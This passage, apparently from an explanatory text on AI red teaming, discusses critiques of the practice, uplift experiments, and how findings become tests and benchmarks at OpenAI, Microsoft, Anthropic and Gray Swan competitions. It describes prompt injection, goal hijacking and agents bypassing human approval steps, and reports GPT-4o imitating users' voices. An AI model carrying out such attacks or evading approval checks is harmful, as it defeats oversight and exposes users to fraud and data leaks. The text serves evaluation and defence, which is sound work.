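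This was a criticism of how people talked about red teaming more than of the method. The 2024 paper accepts that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, and proposes questions they should answer, such as who is on the team, what access they have and who is responsible for fixing what they find. A year later, Bullwinkel and colleagues published the scheme that Microsoft's red team uses to describe threats, and five case studies. That is a real improvement in openness, but with only five cases from more than 80 operations, outsiders still can't check most of the work.

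### Starting earlier and stopping later

Other critics, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most red teams concentrate on flaws in a finished model, although red teaming was originally meant to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out. They want it to cover seven stages of a product's life: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the first stage, for example, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. They also think that much of what people call AI red teaming is testing that could be structured and automated. On this view, Microsoft's scanning tool may be useful, but it doesn't serve the purpose of red teaming.

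Microsoft's red team could partly answer this objection by saying that it already tests whole products, with their filters and tools, as well as models. But testing a finished product is too late to question whether the company should have built it. The harder problem for Majumdar and colleagues is that reviewing a business plan, checking a dataset and attacking a chatbot require different skills. They propose teams with mixed expertise and distinguish red teaming the whole system from red teaming the model. Even so, calling all of these activities red teaming could make it harder to know what a company has done when it reports that it "red teamed" a product.

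Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red teams stop too soon. An exercise typically ends when the model produces harmful text, without anyone checking whether a person could use the text to do harm or could have found the same information with a web search. Vaccaro and colleagues want experiments that measure "harmful capability uplift", the extra ability to cause harm that people get from a model. These would compare at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people working with the model. If people score 10 on a task with ordinary tools and 30 with the model, the uplift is 30/10 = 3. The model's score alone helps researchers judge whether the people contributed anything or just copied its work.

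This objection is strong when the worry is about weapons or hacking, because the harm depends on what someone does with the answer, but it is much weaker when the answer itself does the harm. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, it hardly matters what the teenager could have found on the web. The ratio can also mislead on its own, because a model that raises the chance of a successful attack from 0.1% to 0.5% has the same fivefold uplift as one that raises it from 10% to 50%.

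Such experiments are also slow and hard to run. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they have to find a safe task and show that it predicts performance on the dangerous one. Because a large study can take months, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores to estimate the uplift from new versions of a model, with human trials as spot checks. Both methods require researchers to decide first which harmful abilities to test, and red teams are one source of ideas.

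## How do red-team findings become new tests?

Red teams can supply tests as well as suggest what to test, because a prompt that made one model fail can be reused to test the next. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI does this with findings from outside experts who test its products.

OpenAI's rule for choosing a method resembles Lesson 3's argument about timing. Human testers are most useful where no reliable benchmark exists yet and nobody knows the system well enough to say what a good one would measure. If trusted tests already exist for a topic, the company can use those instead. Ahmad and colleagues expect such tests to improve, so a topic that needs human testers now may not need them later. Switching also makes economic sense, because red-team findings can go out of date when the product changes,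 and a saved test is cheap to run again.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

An OpenAI red teamer usually records the prompt, the output, the harm category, a risk rating and the reasons for the rating. The company then has to decide whether one of its policies covers the example and, if so, whether the output breaks that policy. If no policy applies, the company can write one or change how it wants the model to behave.

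In 2024, red teamers testing GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. A model that copies voices could help with fraud or impersonation, but it is hard to measure how much. OpenAI decided that the assistant should use only its preset voices, and built a test that detects any departure from them. This is easier than measuring the risk of fraud, and it seems a good substitute because an assistant that never leaves its preset voices can't impersonate the person it is talking to.

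Red teamers don't have the final say on which findings become tests. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, and the company writes the policies. A red teamer could therefore report what they consider a serious harm and never see a test for it. Ahmad and colleagues also say that red teaming needs thresholds set by people outside the company.

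### New harm categories at Microsoft

Sometimes a finding doesn't fit any existing harm category. In April 2025, Microsoft's red team published a list of the ways AI agents fail, based mostly on interviews, forecasts and some early experience. Its June 2026 update, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, added the seven categories mentioned earlier, including "goal hijacking", "inter-agent trust escalation" and "session context contamination". Microsoft writes that a year of testing real agents "confirmed some predictions, falsified others" and revealed failures nobody had anticipated.

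This is good evidence for Lesson 3's claim that red teams find new kinds of harm, but the red team was not the only source. Microsoft gives three other reasons for the update:

- Open-source software for building agents spread quickly, and an audit of one popular package, OpenClaw, found 512 vulnerabilities.
- In 2025, public databases listed 99 vulnerabilities in software related to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools.
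- Agents that operate a computer through its screen went from research into real products.

One of the new categories covers the Model Context Protocol, and another covers agents that use screens. Both probably came at least as much from public reports and new products as from the red team's own discoveries.

The failure that the red teamers exploited most consistently, bypassing the step where a human is supposed to approve an agent's actions, was also on the original list. Experts had predicted it, and the red team showed that they were right. Microsoft doesn't say in its announcement which predictions turned out to be false, so it is hard to judge how good the forecasts were overall.

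Microsoft now tells other red teams to add all seven categories to what they test. It also warns that testing a model alone will not reveal some of these failures, which supports Lesson 3's point about context.

### Turning one prompt into many

OpenAI turned a handful of red-team findings into an automated test for DALL-E 3, its 2023 image generator. Open-ended red teaming had found weaknesses involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI chose some of these topics and had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the red teamers' own.

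The company also needed a way to check the results. In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites the user's request before the image generator receives it. A classifier based on GPT-4 checked whether the language model had either refused a forbidden request or rewritten it so that it complied with the policy. Nobody had to look at any pictures, which made the test easy to repeat. But a request that looked harmless in writing and still produced a harmful picture would have passed. The test may also have missed some kinds of harmful request because GPT-4 both wrote the examples and checked the results. A model that doesn't recognise some kind of request as harmful is probably less likely to write examples of it and less likely to flag them.

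A finding can also lead to a test without supplying any of its prompts. Red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could read and write text in encoded forms such as Base64, a common way of representing data as letters and digits. OpenAI then built tests of a more general version of this ability, measuring whether the model could encrypt or compress a text so that another model could recover it.

### What a saved prompt leaves out

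A prompt is only part of what a red teamer knows. If Microsoft had saved only the prompts from its scam test, the record would have left out the voice tools that let the system talk to a victim. Ahmad and colleagues expect red teamers to need more detailed records as products involve longer conversations and more tools.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. They conclude that the way these people think about risk leads them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. Some datasets come from human conversations, while others recycle existing collections, so a prompt may no longer reflect the situation that made it worrying. Twenty-two interviews can't establish how common the problem is, but the conclusion fits Yu and colleagues' finding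 that most safety benchmarks test single, isolated exchanges.

The red teamer's judgment is even harder to preserve in a test. A simple rule could replace it for GPT-4o's voice, but Ahmad and colleagues point out that as models become more capable, people will need more expertise to tell how risky an answer is. A chemist might see at once that an alarming answer would never work in practice. An automated judge that has learned from the chemist's past ratings may miss this, especially if the answer fails for a new reason.

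### Rerunning the test after every change

According to Microsoft, the lessons of red teaming tend to stay in reports on individual products, even though an attack on one agent will often work on another with minor changes. RAMPART, a tool Microsoft released in May 2026 for engineers who are still building a product, lets them turn a finding into a regression test and rerun it after every change. It uses attack methods from PyRIT, a toolkit mainly for security researchers looking for problems in finished products.

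An engineer writes a short program that connects to the agent, runs the scenario and checks what the agent did, including which tools it used. If the agent fails, the team can block the change, as it would for any other bug. The team can also try variations on the original attack to check that a fix works against more than one wording.

Agents don't behave the same way every time, so RAMPART can repeat a test and apply a rule such as requiring safe behaviour in at least 80% of runs. How much a pass is worth depends on the number of runs. If an agent is safe in a share *s* of runs, and the runs are independent, its chance of passing with *n* runs is

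Σ C(*n*, *k*) *s*ᵏ (1 − *s*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* from 0.8*n* to *n*

where *k* is the number of safe runs and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which runs those are. The agents in this table are invented for illustration and are not Microsoft's examples.

| True share of safe runs | Chance of passing with 10 runs | Chance of passing with 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 8% |
| 80% | 68% | 58% |
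| 90% | 93% | 99% |

An agent that is safe only 70% of the time passes more than a third of the ten-run tests. Rerunning the test after each change helps, because this agent would pass five in a row less than 1% of the time, but customers might already be using it by the time it fails. An agent that is safe 90% of the time is good enough but still fails 7% of ten-run tests. If engineers get used to these false alarms and rerun each failed test until it passes, the 70% agent will pass too.

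For some harms, 80% is also a very low bar. An agent that leaked a customer's records one time in five would pass more often than not. Engineers can choose a stricter rule, but an agent that fails once in 100 runs would still pass ten runs out of ten about 90% of the time. Microsoft says a finding turned into a RAMPART test "never silently regresses", which is too strong. The test makes engineers much more likely to notice if an old failure returns, provided they run it often enough.

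### A benchmark made from a competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger effort to turn red-team findings into a benchmark. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan hosted a month-long online competition with prizes, in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents based on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 60,000, or roughly one in 30, succeeded. The organisers had defined in advance which harmful behaviour counted as a success in each scenario, so participants were looking for new attacks rather than new harms.

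*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* explains that the organisers built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark by filtering the successful attacks with a stricter AI judge, then sampling up to five for each combination of scenario and model. This produced 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840 (44 scenarios × 22 models × 5), so almost every model must have had several attacks against it that passed the filter in almost every scenario.

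Discarding the failed attempts makes the test demanding, but it also means that every attack in the benchmark has already worked at least once. The score therefore measures how well a model resists proven attacks, and is poor evidence of how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues would recognise this as a problem of validity.

Zou and colleagues ran the benchmark on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks, most models broke them in close to 100%. Two of the 19 models had not been in the competition, so the attacks also worked on models they weren't designed for.

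### How quickly the benchmark wore out

Later models did much better. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark, probably the same one, succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. In June 2026, less than a year after Zou and colleagues published ART, Anthropic wrote that its models had scored near the best possible on it for several releases. The company decided to stop using ART as its main benchmark for prompt injection, a type of attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too well for the tests to be informative.

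The replacement for ART also came from red teaming. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, in which 464 people attacked 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts. Participants kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate, so they did not seem to be running out of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold new competitions and update the benchmark every quarter, because fixed benchmarks go out of date quickly.

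By September 2026, a version of this benchmark had 1,804 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an attack success rate of 1.0% after 15 attempts for that model. The best model from another company had a rate of 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The benchmark was therefore still useful for comparing companies, even though Anthropic's newest model had little room left to improve.

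Once developers know about an attack, they can train their models to resist it. A falling attack success rate may therefore mean that a model has become harder to attack in general, or only that it can now resist attacks like the ones in the benchmark.

Anthropic has some evidence of general improvement. In a one-week competition with 11 new scenarios, expert red teamers succeeded in 0.19% of their attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 1.41% against the older Sonnet 4.6. The red teamers could invent attacks during the competition, so memorising old attacks can't fully explain the difference.

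Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, but that score was a poor guide to how the model would do in a different setting. In Anthropic's own test of agents using a web browser, at least one of ten attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 environments. None succeeded with the product's additional safeguards, so the browser result for the model alone was also a poor guide to the safety of the protected product.

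Building a benchmark from red-team findings can also make comparisons unfair. Attackers in a red-teaming competition tailor their attacks to the models they are testing, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that were not in the competition. A new model may look safer than its predecessor partly because the attacks were not tailored to it. Anthropic now leaves out benchmark results for models that took part in the competitions, which makes the comparison fairer but makes progress over time harder to track.

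Keeping the attacks secret can make a benchmark last longer, because it is harder for developers to train on them. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software but withheld most of the attacks, releasing 95 that had worked on a Qwen model and failed against every closed-source model. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and gave British and American government institutes the full data. Secrecy also prevents most outsiders from checking whether the prompts test the harm they are meant to test.

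OpenAI responded to worn-out tests by training GPT-Red, a model that searches for new weaknesses so that the company can fix them before wider release. This keeps the attacks new, but testing whether a model resists attacks may not reveal a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses this gap for the most capable models by committing developers who sign it to open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. It lists both benchmarks and red teaming among the evaluation methods they can use.
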